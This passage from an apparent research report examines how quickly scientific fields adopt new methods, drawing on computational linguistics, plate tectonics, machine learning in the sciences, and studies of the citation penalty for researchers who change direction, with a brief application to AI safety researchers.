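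Language researchers began to change course at about the same time. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) applied a topic model to about 12,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's journal and conferences. For each year, they calculated the average share of a paper that the model assigned to each topic. The topic they labelled "probabilistic models" began to rise around 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that scored highest on this and a related statistical topic, six were about speech or had authors who had already published on it. Five appeared at COLING, an international conference, and only one at ACL, which suggests that ACL was slower to accept the new work.

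DARPA's contests probably sped up a change that was already under way. The dates match, but researchers must have begun most of the papers published in 1988 before that year's clear result, and some of the most influential came from speech groups at IBM and AT&T that had long used statistics.

Hall and colleagues' figures cannot give a takeover time because their model divides a paper that parses sentences statistically between a parsing topic and a probability topic. No single topic would approach 90% even if every paper used statistics. A better measure is the share of papers that use statistics at all. Church plots two independent surveys of papers at ACL meetings, one by Bob Moore and the other by Fred Jelinek, who had led IBM's work on statistical speech recognition. Church and Liberman (2021) write in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at ACL conferences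 were statistical in 1990 and nearly all were a decade later.

The takeover time then depends on what "very few" means:

| Statistical share in 1990 | Statistical share in 2000 | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 years |
| 5% | 95% | 7.5 years |
| 2% | 98% | 5.6 years |

Any of these is slower than computer vision's turn to deep learning, which took three to four years, but still fast for a change that required people trained in linguistics and logic to learn probability.

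Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, used the same archive to study when the field settled down again. For each year from 1980 to 2008, they counted how many people published in each pair of topics, and looked for runs of years with similar patterns. They found three stable periods, 1980–1988, 1989–1994 and 2002–2008. Between 1995 and 2001, no year closely resembled any other, because authors kept changing topics. By this measure the reorganisation lasted about 14 years, from 1988 to 2002, so a field can evidently agree on a method some years before its researchers agree on what to do with it.

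The middle period, 1989–1994, coincides with a series of government evaluations. Researchers who wanted to attend the Message Understanding Conferences had to enter a contest in which programs read messages and filled in forms about the events described. Another contest tested systems that answered spoken questions about flights. DARPA also ran workshops to bring speech and language researchers together, and strongly encouraged its grantees to take part. Anderson and colleagues found that the evaluations brought new people into the field and linked its early topics to later probabilistic work.

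The same workshops show how a funder can create a temporary surge in publications. Hall and colleagues found a huge spike in speech recognition papers in the archive from 1989 to 1994, when DARPA held its workshops. Most of the speech researchers stopped publishing there once the workshops ended, though language researchers kept using their statistical methods. A forecaster in 1992 might have wrongly concluded from the spike that speech was taking over language research.

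Church's less flattering explanation for the success of statistical methods is that the field lowered its aims. Researchers had spent years on very hard problems such as full language understanding. The statistical camp proposed simpler ones that they could solve, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. So statistical methods won partly because the field came to care about different problems, and they did not beat symbolic methods at everything it had cared about in 1985.

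Hall and colleagues' data partly support this. Research on meaning fell sharply as a share of the literature between 1978 and 2001, while applications grew. But the decline began ten years before the statistical turn, so statistics cannot be the whole cause. Researchers also cited some neighbouring fields less. Reiter's *The Shrinking Horizons of CL* compared the works cited in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 1995 and 2005. Mathematical and statistical journals rose from 3% to 10% of citations, while citations of psychology fell steeply, even though psychologists had made great progress on language in those years.

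The early 1990s were the end of a long funding drought, and Church thinks this made researchers more receptive to an approach that promised dependable results. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), Wayne revived US funding by emphasising evaluation, and no other kind of programme could have been funded there at the time. Because the grants were attached to the benchmarks, it is hard to separate their effects.

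### Plate tectonics

Plate tectonics is a theory, so it does not meet this report's definition of a method breakthrough. It is still a useful comparison because new instruments supplied the evidence for it, and it is perhaps the best-known example of scientists across a whole field changing their minds quickly.

Wegener, a German meteorologist, began arguing in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and the two continents have matching rock layers and share many fossils from before a certain date but few from after it. Most geologists rejected the idea, mainly because the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. By the 1940s it had few supporters. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how scholars have explained the episode, describes what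 changed after that.

In the 1950s a very sensitive magnetometer allowed physicists to measure the faint magnetism of old rocks. Lava is magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field as it cools, so it records where the pole was relative to the rock at that time. The records from Europe and North America differed consistently, but the difference disappeared if one assumed that the two continents had once been joined. This led one leading researcher, Keith Runcorn, to accept continental drift, which he had opposed. Most geologists were not persuaded, because few knew enough about rock magnetism to judge the evidence and the specialists themselves were divided.

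Meanwhile, echo sounders revealed a worldwide system of ridges on the ocean floor. Harry Hess proposed in 1960 that new floor forms at these ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. This removed the old objection that continents could not plough through the sea bed. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out a test. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if the floor spreads from a ridge, the rocks on either side should form stripes of alternating magnetism that mirror each other.

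Walter Pitman found a nearly perfect mirror image in a survey line across a Pacific ridge, and geologists saw it at a meeting in April 1966. In November Lynn Sykes confirmed a second prediction, about the direction the sea floor slips along breaks between sections of ridge. The review quotes the historian Ursula Marvin, who dates the change among American scientists to between the winter of 1966 and the spring of 1967.

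That is probably too fast for the profession as a whole. In April 1967, geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet think it amounted to proof, according to Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*. The physicist James Trefil gives a slightly longer estimate of less than five years from the arrival of the data in the mid-1960s. None of these estimates is based on a representative survey of geologists' beliefs.

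A yes-or-no survey might have missed some of the remaining disagreement anyway. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the American science education group NCSE, describes how sceptics came to accept moving plates for the last 200 million years, for which the ocean floor provides a record, but not for earlier periods. Americans had also been especially hostile to Wegener's theory. Few of them studied the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the evidence lay, so most were not working on the problems that drift solved.

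### Machine learning in other sciences

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) made the broadest count of machine learning outside AI in *From inference to prediction*. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a database covering all academic subjects, for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million matching publications from 1990 to 2025. They excluded matches where a term had another meaning, such as "neural network" for part of a brain in neuroscience or "GPT" for a liver enzyme in pharmacology.

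In the 1990s, these techniques appeared in less than 2% of papers in every broad domain of science. The share jumped in 2015, three years after AlexNet, most strongly in the physical sciences but noticeably in the other domains too. Part of the jump is AI research itself, because the physical sciences here include computer science and engineering. Across the whole dataset, papers using these techniques make up 15% of computer science, 6% of engineering and 3% of medicine. Recent shares must be higher, since these figures include the years before 2015.

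Méndez Isla and colleagues mainly study a shift from techniques for inference to techniques for prediction. Inference means working out how one thing affects another. A medical researcher might use logistic regression, for example, to estimate how much smoking raises the odds of a disease. A deep neural network may better predict which patients will fall ill, but nobody can read the effect of smoking from its millions of parameters. They find predictive techniques displacing inferential ones even in health and social science, where researchers have traditionally wanted models they can interpret. They describe two waves: deep learning from 2015 to 2021 and then, from 2022, reliance on commercial models whose data and workings outsiders cannot inspect.

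The direction of change is plausible, but the search may exaggerate the change, because authors are more likely to name a new neural network in an abstract than a routine regression. The figure of 3% for medicine is also too high as a measure of modern AI, because the list of 255 techniques includes linear and logistic regression, which statisticians used long before the term "machine learning" existed.

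Other counts that Méndez Isla and colleagues cite allow a rough estimate of speed. The OECD found that AI-related publications grew by 23% a year from 2015. If the total number of scientific papers had stayed constant, AI's share would also have grown by 23% a year, and while the share is small its odds grow at almost the same rate. That gives a k of about 0.21 and a takeover time of 21 years. The real takeover time would be longer, because the total did grow. In PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, AI-related publications increased 36-fold between 2000 and 2022. The same reasoning gives a takeover time of at least 27 years, though this average over the whole period hides faster growth after 2015.

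These figures describe speed and are not forecasts. AI's share of biomedical papers is nowhere near 90% and may never reach it. Another study they cite followed 333 research fields and found that by 2021 more than 98% of them had some researchers using AI. AI spread to nearly every field long before most researchers in a typical field used it.

Counts of techniques are even less useful for measuring how a single tool changed its own specialty. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, solved a problem that had been open for 50 years. But a biologist can look up a predicted structure without mentioning neural networks, and an experimentalist can start from a prediction and keep measuring. Structural biology may therefore have changed a great deal without much change in the wording of its abstracts.

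A smaller case shows how quickly one tool can replace another when the user's job stays the same. A researcher gives a topic model a set of documents and gets back a list of topics to interpret. Hall and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues both used latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model from 2003. Méndez Isla and colleagues, citing work from 2025, report that BERTopic, a transformer-based topic model first released in 2020, has displaced it as the standard for large-scale text analysis. If that is right, the change took about five years.

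### Methods that faded

All these cases are famous because the new approach won. This selection bias matters most to a forecaster, who has to judge a promising method before knowing whether it will succeed.

Expert systems are the best-documented failure in AI. They drew conclusions by applying if-then rules to a database of facts that specialists supplied. They worked well on narrow tasks, such as reading the output of a mass spectrometer or deciding which loans a bank customer could have. According to Koch and Peterson, investment grew very quickly from the late 1970s as companies promised systems for much harder problems, including medical diagnosis. But people had to enter every relationship by hand, and the systems made absurd mistakes when one was missing. One system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men can't have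 such diseases.

By 1984 two prominent AI researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, were warning that the technology was 15 years old and its intelligence limited. Companies closed, grants became scarce, and many researchers left for industry. At the height of the boom, an observer looking at money and start-ups would have seen most of the signs of a takeover, but no direct comparison with other methods on a shared problem. Before the contests, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for. According to a history the agency commissioned, they relied partly on how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

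A method that fails can also recover later. Church and Liberman count three waves of enthusiasm for neural networks. Criticism ended the first after 1969, and statistical methods with better mathematical foundations gradually displaced the second in the 1990s. In 2000 neural networks would have belonged on a list of promising methods that faded, but by 2015 they were the standard example of a method that succeeded.

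Even experts who know this history well have misjudged what comes next. Church argued that language research swings between rules and statistics every couple of decades, and suggested that rules might return in the 2010s. Church and Liberman later acknowledged that researchers did rebel against the prevailing methods, but by adopting neural networks, which moved the field even further from hand-written rules.

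### What made some changes faster?

The table compares the durations. The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a rate calculated from paper counts is much stronger evidence than a participant's memory.

| Change | What the duration measures | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision to deep learning | Takeover time, from CVPR titles, 2013–2016 | 3.7 years | Count by Pont-Tuset |
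| Language research to statistics | Takeover time at ACL, about 1990–2000 | 5.6 to 10 years | Verbal summary by Church and Liberman |
| Language research to statistics | First rise in 1988 to a stable pattern of topics in 2002 | 14 years | Counts by Hall and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues |
| Geology to plate tectonics | Arrival of decisive data to general acceptance | Under 5 years | Recollection by Trefil |
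| Geology to plate tectonics | Wegener's proposal in 1912 to 1967 | 55 years | Histories |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation to BERTopic | Release to standard tool | About 5 years | Remark by Méndez Isla and colleagues |
| All sciences to AI | Takeover time at the growth rate since 2015 | Over 21 years, if ever | OECD count |
| Biomedicine to AI | Takeover time at the growth rate of 2000–2022 | Over 27 years, if ever | PubMed count |
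| US road transport from horses to cars | 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 12 years | Count by Grubler |

These differences may arise because fields move faster when they have agreed benchmarks. Computer vision had the ImageNet contest and changed within four years. Language research fits this explanation less well. Speech recognition had a clear winner by 1988, yet ACL papers took most of the following decade to change. The delay makes more sense if researchers respond mainly to benchmarks for their own task, since contests on language understanding began only around 1989.

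Geology had no benchmark, but the magnetic stripes served a similar purpose. Vine and Matthews had published their prediction before anyone had the data to confirm it, and a geologist could see at a glance whether the two sides of the profile matched. The earlier magnetic evidence also supported drift, but only specialists could interpret it, and it persuaded few people. A test seems to help when most of the field can understand and accept its result. Researchers in medicine and social science often disagree about whether accuracy is the right thing to test, which may be one reason deep learning has spread more slowly there.

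The availability of tools and data explains the delay before a new method takes over better than it explains how fast the takeover then happens. It took about twenty years for computers and recordings to become adequate for hidden Markov models. Statistical work on text needed large collections of it. Church quotes a 1993 passage in which researchers recall that a million words had counted as a large collection only ten years earlier, whereas many laboratories by then had hundreds of millions. Deep networks likewise could not take over until graphics cards and labelled photographs were available. Once the tools and data existed, adoption was sometimes fast, but not always. Deep learning software is now free to download, and most medical papers still do not use it.

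The third candidate is whether researchers can keep using their old skills. Some geologists feared they could not, and in 1928 R. T. Chamberlin complained that believing Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of learning and starting again. But the philosopher Michael Ruse, whose analysis appears in *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, argues that geologists kept their general methods and went on studying the same earthquakes, volcanoes and rocks. They could accept the new theory without having to learn a new trade, which may help explain why so many accepted it within a few years. Language researchers who had specialised in hand-written grammars had more to relearn, and their field took longer.

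Computer vision is an exception. Deep learning made years of expertise in designing visual features much less valuable, yet the field changed faster than language research had. Perhaps deep learning's lead on ImageNet was so large that sticking with older methods made little sense. Old skills can also slow a change when they remain useful. A medical researcher who wants to know how much a drug lowers blood pressure can still get a good answer from a regression, and has little reason to replace it with a neural network that predicts blood pressure better but does not isolate the drug's effect.

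## Who makes the change, and what does moving cost a researcher?

When researchers move far from their earlier work, journals usually accept less of the new work and other researchers cite it less. During the turn to deep learning, however, machine-learning researchers who stayed close to their old work lost citations relative to those who moved. Researchers already in a field can respond to an upheaval within months, but newcomers probably supply much of the later growth. The evidence for newcomers' role in AI is indirect.

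### Measuring a change of direction

The broadest evidence on the cost of moving comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025). They counted how often a paper cites each journal and compared the result with the journals its author had cited over the previous three years. Their measure is

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a lists the new paper's references to each journal and b lists the author's earlier references. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if they cite the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common, so pivot size runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

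Suppose an author's earlier papers cite journal A 40 times and journal B 30 times. The length of this list of counts, |b|, is √(40² + 30²) = 50. If a new paper has 20 references, all to journal B, then |a| is 20 and a · b is 20 × 30 = 600. The cosine similarity is 600 / (20 × 50) = 0.6.

| References in the new paper | Cosine similarity | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to journal A, 6 to journal B | 1 | 0 |
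| 20 to journal B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 to journal C | 0 | 1 |

When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average those authors' pivots. They include only researchers with at least five papers, so their data cover changes of direction but not entry into research.

Three people who published on COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the pivot measure. The first had worked mostly on mathematical models of crime and then wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95. The second moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third already studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot of 0.18.

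### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 by pivot size and counted as hits those among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. On average, papers with the smallest pivots ranked at the 58th percentile of citations, and those with the largest ranked at the 36th.

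Papers in the lowest tenth by pivot size are three to seven times as likely as those in the highest tenth to pass the citation thresholds that Hill and colleagues tried, from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. The gap widens as the threshold rises, whereas it would narrow if changing direction were a gamble that usually fails but occasionally succeeds hugely.

These figures leave out work that was never published. Hill and colleagues therefore followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were, a rate 35% lower. If the same were true of research in general, about 1.4% of the work with the largest pivots would become a hit, instead of 2.2%.

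Few researchers go from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1. When researchers publish in a new broad field (the database has 22, each covering many specialties), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate an increase of that size with about a 40% lower chance of a hit.

The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 narrower fields examined, and in 88% of fields it has grown steeper over the five decades. One possible reason is that researchers now have to learn more before they can contribute to an unfamiliar subject. Inventors also face a penalty. In 91% of technology classes, patents further from an inventor's earlier ones are less likely to become highly cited, and for publicly listed companies they are also worth less to investors. Academic referees cannot be the whole explanation, since they do not decide which patents to grant.

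### Does moving cause the loss?

The raw comparison could mislead if less successful researchers change direction more often. To check for this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. The table gives the estimated fall in a paper's chance of being a hit if its pivot is 1 instead of 0, assuming a straight-line relationship.

| Comparison | Fall in the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| Papers by any authors, 2005–2010 | 7.5 percentage points |
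| Papers by the same author | 4.1 points |
| Papers by the same author in the same journal | 3.1 points |
| Researchers who had cited a paper at least twice before its retraction | 19 points |
| Psychologists who had repeatedly cited a finding that failed to replicate | 112 points |

Nearly half of the raw penalty disappears when papers by the same author are compared, so that part must come from differences between people. The penalty shrinks further when the papers also appeared in the same journal, and so passed the same journal's review and reached roughly the same readers. Reputation and choice of journal may therefore explain part of the penalty, but a good deal remains.

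Comparing researchers with themselves does not account for why they move when they do. Running out of good ideas may lead a researcher both to change direction and to write less influential papers. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had an outside reason to change direction, the retraction of a paper they had cited but not written. Using 13,455 retracted papers, they compared researchers who had cited one before its retraction with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. They measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the retraction.

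Relative to the comparison group, researchers who had cited the retracted paper at least twice moved further from their earlier work (by 0.037 on the pivot scale), and their share of hits fell by 0.7 percentage points. Both effects were smaller among all researchers who had cited it at least once (0.025 on the pivot scale and 0.4 percentage points). This pattern makes sense if retractions disrupt researchers more when they rely more on the retracted work.

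This is good evidence that researchers lose influence when the findings they build on are retracted, because they did not choose the timing. It is weaker evidence that changing direction caused the loss. Multiplying the pivot increase of 0.037 by the 4.1-point penalty found among papers by the same author gives an expected fall of only 0.15 points, about a fifth of the fall that occurred. Forced moves may reduce influence much more than voluntary ones, but a retraction can also hurt researchers in other ways, for example by making months of finished work useless or by making readers suspicious of the whole subject.

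The last two rows of the table are calculated as if the move caused the entire loss. This can give badly wrong results, as the psychology figure shows. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008, and 64 failed to replicate. Among 843 researchers who had relied on the failed studies, pivot size rose by 0.014 while the share of hits fell by 1.5 percentage points. Scaling this up to a full pivot gives a fall of 112 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is also very imprecise.

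### A pull instead of a push

COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to move that was unrelated to the quality of their earlier work. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020. The median pivot size was 0.82 for these papers and 0.60 for other papers that year. Citations had not yet built up, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by how often its journal had published hits.

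Researchers who moved further from their earlier work to study COVID-19 tended to publish in less influential journals, even after accounting for career stage, past impact, team size, new co-authors and grant funding. COVID-19 teams were 28% larger than is normal in their fields and included unusually many new co-authors. Papers with larger teams and more new co-authors tended to do better, which is consistent with researchers bringing in expertise they lacked. But bigger pivots did worse within both large and small teams.

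The penalty was less widespread for COVID-19 papers, though, appearing in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Many of these fields had few COVID-19 papers, so some of the difference is probably noise. Outsiders may also lose less when a subject is so new that it has few established experts. If so, researchers who move immediately after a method breakthrough might lose less than those who move ten years later, though a pandemic is an extreme case to generalise from.

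### How far to trust the measure

Some of the penalty may be deserved. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that a cell biologist who wants to study linguistics must learn that field's history and methods before contributing responsibly, and that this is meant to be hard. On this view, researchers who move are cited less partly because their work is weaker, so making reviewers friendlier to outsiders would not remove the whole penalty.

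Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise a reviewer's objections to an earlier version of the study, including that the rewards of changing direction may arrive late. Hill and colleagues recalculated the results using citations from the first two, five and ten years after publication and found similar penalties each time. This check would still miss rewards that take decades to arrive.

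Another objection is that pivots are measured by journal, not by field. A researcher can take up a new subject while citing the same journals, or start citing new journals on an old subject. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues classified references by field. But that version uses only 154 fields and misses most changes within a field. By that measure, only 5% of papers have a pivot above 0.5.

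The measure works especially poorly in computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database lists each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so a researcher who cited papers from NeurIPS 2012 and now cites papers from NeurIPS 2013 seems to have changed direction. But a vision researcher who switches to deep learning may go on citing the same journals and hardly register as moving. Three small areas of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware, are among the ten fields with no penalty. Larger areas of computing do show a penalty, but these problems make its measured size unreliable.

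A study of physicists seems to contradict the penalty. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, followed 14,726 people with at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They sorted papers into 67 branches of physics and compared each person's first eight papers with the last eight, using the same cosine formula. The more the mix of branches had changed, the more likely the later papers were to be better cited than the earlier ones. This held after they adjusted for differences in citation rates between branches. Physicists who moved further did not publish more slowly.

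Selection explains part of the disagreement. A physicist who moved and then failed to publish never reached 16 papers, so the sample contains only people whose move worked out at least that well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results therefore describe researchers who become established in a new area, and are weak evidence of a researcher's chances of doing so.

Hill and colleagues measure how far a single paper is from its author's previous three years of work, whereas Yu and colleagues measure how far a researcher moves over a career. Yu and colleagues found that the career-long change was almost perfectly correlated with the average change between neighbouring groups of papers, which suggests that most researchers moved gradually.

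Many small moves can add up to a complete change. A researcher could go from citing only journal A to citing only journal B in six equal turns of 15 degrees (cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists). Each paper would have a pivot of 1 − cos 15°, or about 0.03, relative to the one before, but the last would have a pivot of 1 relative to the first because they cite no journals in common. So it's quite possible that large jumps set researchers back even if those who change direction gradually do well.

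### Changing discipline before a career begins

Established researchers lose expertise, contacts and reputation when they change fields. PhD applicants have much less to lose, so studying them helps separate those losses from the difficulty of entering a new discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the PhD. The study measured the distance between the two subjects using the text of published abstracts.

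Applicants who made an average-sized change of subject were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted. The university admitted 15% of applicants, so this is a relative fall of 5.3%, similar to the fall associated with undergraduate grades 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The comparison adjusts for test scores, research experience and other differences between applicants. Among those who enrolled, students who had made an average-sized change had a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time.

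Xiang and colleagues found no difference in how much the two groups published or how often other researchers cited them. They also found no sign that the students who changed subject were more likely to have outstanding success. However, the admissions committee had turned away many applicants and may have admitted only the most promising applicants from other subjects.

Given the admissions result, lost reputation is unlikely to explain the whole penalty for established researchers. Applicants may lack training, or committees may doubt their commitment. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to reduce the admission penalty by about three-quarters, although this estimate is statistically uncertain on the main measure of distance. Young researchers do face a penalty for entering a new field, but it is fairly small compared with the 40% fall in the chance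 of a hit associated with switching broad fields later.

### When staying costs more

The usual penalty for moving is measured against staying in a field that still rewards the old work. A method breakthrough can change those rewards. Bao and colleagues followed machine-learning researchers before and after AlexNet. They found no clear relationship before 2013 between a paper's similarity to its author's earlier work and how often it was cited. Afterwards, each 10-point rise in similarity (on a scale from 0 to 100) went with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in the paper's citation rank.

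The penalty for staying was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew slowly to about 2.8 percentile points per 10 points of similarity in 2022. A researcher who waited a year or two to see whether deep learning would last apparently lost little.

Some of this disadvantage comes from the declining popularity of older subjects rather than from the researchers themselves. It shrank by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year. They cannot tell how much of the rest comes from differences in the quality of the work and how much from the tastes of reviewers and readers.

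Researchers who stayed also published more, by about 0.28 papers a year for each 10 points of similarity. Each person's number of papers multiplied by their average citation rank still rises with similarity, so someone whose employer counted papers, or even papers weighted by citations, had little reason to move. This may be why prolific researchers moved less. Each extra paper in one year was associated with about 3 more points of similarity the next year, whereas earlier citation success made very little difference.

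The effect on citations is less certain than the effect on output. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013, one of whom later stayed closer to their old work. Those who stayed closer published 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The main result also disappears if everyone who left the conferences is assumed to have had no further impact, though Bao and colleagues reasonably consider that assumption extreme.

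### Conversion or entry?

According to Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, a new idea wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up used to it. In its strong form, the principle would mean that fields change almost entirely because new researchers enter them. It also implies that older scientists should be slower to adopt new ideas.

The evidence on age is mixed. Bao and colleagues cite research in which senior geologists accepted plate tectonics faster than junior ones, but also a 2026 study in which scientists relied more on older ideas as their careers went on. They draw on work by David Hull and colleagues that tested Planck's principle to suggest that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age.

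Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty at every career stage. Across all authors, it rose slightly with career length and was about a third larger after 20 years. But when they compared papers by the same person, among researchers with equal recent output, the penalty was largest in the first three years of a career (5 points, against 3.1 for those with at least ten years' experience). That difference could be due to chance, so neither result gives much support to the idea that only young researchers can move without a large penalty.

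The deaths of established scientists provide a more direct test of whether they hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to research areas when an eminent life scientist died early. The working-paper version covers 452 such deaths. Afterwards, the dead scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, while papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6% on average. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

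Azoulay and colleagues conclude that leading scientists keep their position "a bit too long". Outsiders apparently had useful ideas but had been reluctant to bring them into the field. But the 8.6% increase is modest, and a scientist's death does not give a field a better method. The study shows that established scientists can deter outsiders from entering a field, but not that the field can change only after they die.

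In machine learning, the method changed while the established researchers were still alive. Bao and colleagues suggest that a method breakthrough can open a field to outsiders, even when nobody leaves, by making the established researchers' expertise less valuable.

Of the 5,359 researchers in Bao and colleagues' cohort, 1,398 published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2012 and 841 in 2022. Some decline was inevitable, because the cohort included only people who had published there before 2013, and many authors publish at these conferences only once or twice. The people who stopped were mostly junior or had few papers, and were no more attached to their old subjects than those who continued. So there is little sign that deep learning drove out its opponents in particular.

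Researchers who remained often had help changing methods. Just after 2012, the members of the cohort who published tended to work in experienced teams. Over the next few years, a growing share of their co-authors were people they had never published with at these conferences. This is consistent with some established researchers changing methods while newcomers entered the field, though some who appear to have changed may only have put their names on newcomers' work.

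Paper counts are consistent with newcomers accounting for much of the shift to a new method. By Koch and Peterson's estimates, researchers kept publishing on the older methods at about the same rate for years after AlexNet, so deep learning took over without mass conversion. Language models did not need mass conversion either. In the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban counted, papers on language models grew by roughly 3,400 between 2022 and 2025, while papers on everything else grew by more than 7,000. All the growth in language model papers could have come from new authors, but it could equally have come from established researchers who switched to language models while newcomers replaced them in other areas. Bao and colleagues' career records can't settle the question because they end in 2022, just before most of the growth.

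The pandemic shows that conversion of established researchers can be fast when the reason is strong enough. A PhD takes years, so newly trained specialists could not have written the COVID-19 papers of 2020. In 82% of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 had on average been publishing longer than their colleagues who worked on other things. Entry of new researchers takes longer to start but can continue for decades, as each group of students learns the new method from the beginning.

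### What this means for safety researchers

Most people in Hill and colleagues' data on the pivot penalty could have stayed in a field that still had readers. A safety researcher whose subject has lost its importance does not have that option. Hill and colleagues found a 40% lower chance of a hit after switching to a new broad field. On citations alone, such a move becomes worthwhile once staying would reduce the chance by more than 40%. Most safety researchers would also stay within AI when they moved. Someone who has tested game-playing agents for unwanted behaviour and turns to LLMs has to learn about new systems, but can keep many of the same questions.

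The citation penalty may also be temporary. Pivot size is measured against only the previous three years of a researcher's work, so for someone who stays in a new subject, further work on it soon counts as a small pivot. This doesn't prove that citations recover, but the physicists who became established in new areas did well.

Citations are a poor guide to the value of safety research. A test that leads a company to fix a dangerous fault may be very valuable even if few academics cite it, and a widely cited paper may have no effect on any system in use. Researchers, and funders considering whether to pay for retraining, therefore cannot conclude from the citation penalty that a move would do less good than staying.

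Part of the penalty comes from inexperience. A newcomer to a type of AI system may miss a failure that specialists would recognise, and wrongly conclude that the system is safe. One precaution is to work with people who already know the system. The COVID-19 teams and the machine-learning researchers after 2012 took on many new co-authors, but among the COVID-19 papers this did not remove the penalty for large moves.

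## How quickly do money, jobs and computing power follow?

Companies began hiring deep learning researchers within months of AlexNet, but the companies' share of AI papers took years to grow. By 2014, US government grants mentioned deep learning unusually often. That was too late for new grants to have caused the first wave of deep learning papers, so most of the researchers behind those papers must have used money they already had. AI safety research has far less money, and a few private donors supply most of it. They can answer applicants within weeks, but their calls for proposals have taken between five months and a year to reflect new kinds of AI system.

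### Companies

In March 2013, about five months after the ImageNet contest, Google bought the small company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had founded. Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory that December. Companies could move this quickly because they were buying skills that a few people already had. *The De-democratization of AI* explains that nobody understood very well why deep networks worked, so textbooks contained little of the know-how and experienced people were especially valuable. It cites a count showing that large firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

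Investors also moved early. According to the think tank ITIF (2022), AI start-ups received about 3% of the world's venture capital in 2012, 15% in 2016 and over 21% in 2020. About two-thirds of that increase came in the first four years. These figures cover all AI start-ups, including any that used older methods.

Companies took longer to change who wrote the papers. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) identified authors' employers for 14,686 papers from five vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. Software read the affiliations, but people had to correct the results for more than half of the papers.

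| | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one company author | Under 20% | Over 40% |
| Papers with both company and university authors | 15% | 37% |
| Authors who worked only for companies | 7% | 17% |
| Authors with both company and university posts | Under 1% | 9% |
| The 100 most central authors who worked in industry | 20% | Nearly 60% |

The most central authors are those with the highest PageRank, a score that rises when someone writes papers with well-connected people. The last row probably overstates how many of these central authors left universities, because Kotseruba and colleagues classed anyone who had published with a company as industry. That would include a professor with a part-time company post.

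The rise in companies' share of papers from 20% to 40% over nine years gives a k of about 0.11, or a takeover time of about 40 years. For the most central authors, the takeover time is about 22 years. Companies may never reach 90% of either group, but vision researchers changed employers far more slowly than they adopted deep learning, which had a takeover time of 3.7 years at CVPR.

University research also kept growing. Papers without a company author rose from roughly 800 in 2010 to roughly 1,500 in 2019, while the total published at the five conferences rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,500. The dataset contains only 548 papers written solely by company authors, but these received about 23 citations each, compared with 10 for university papers and 12 for joint ones.

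### Computing power and the universities that lost ground

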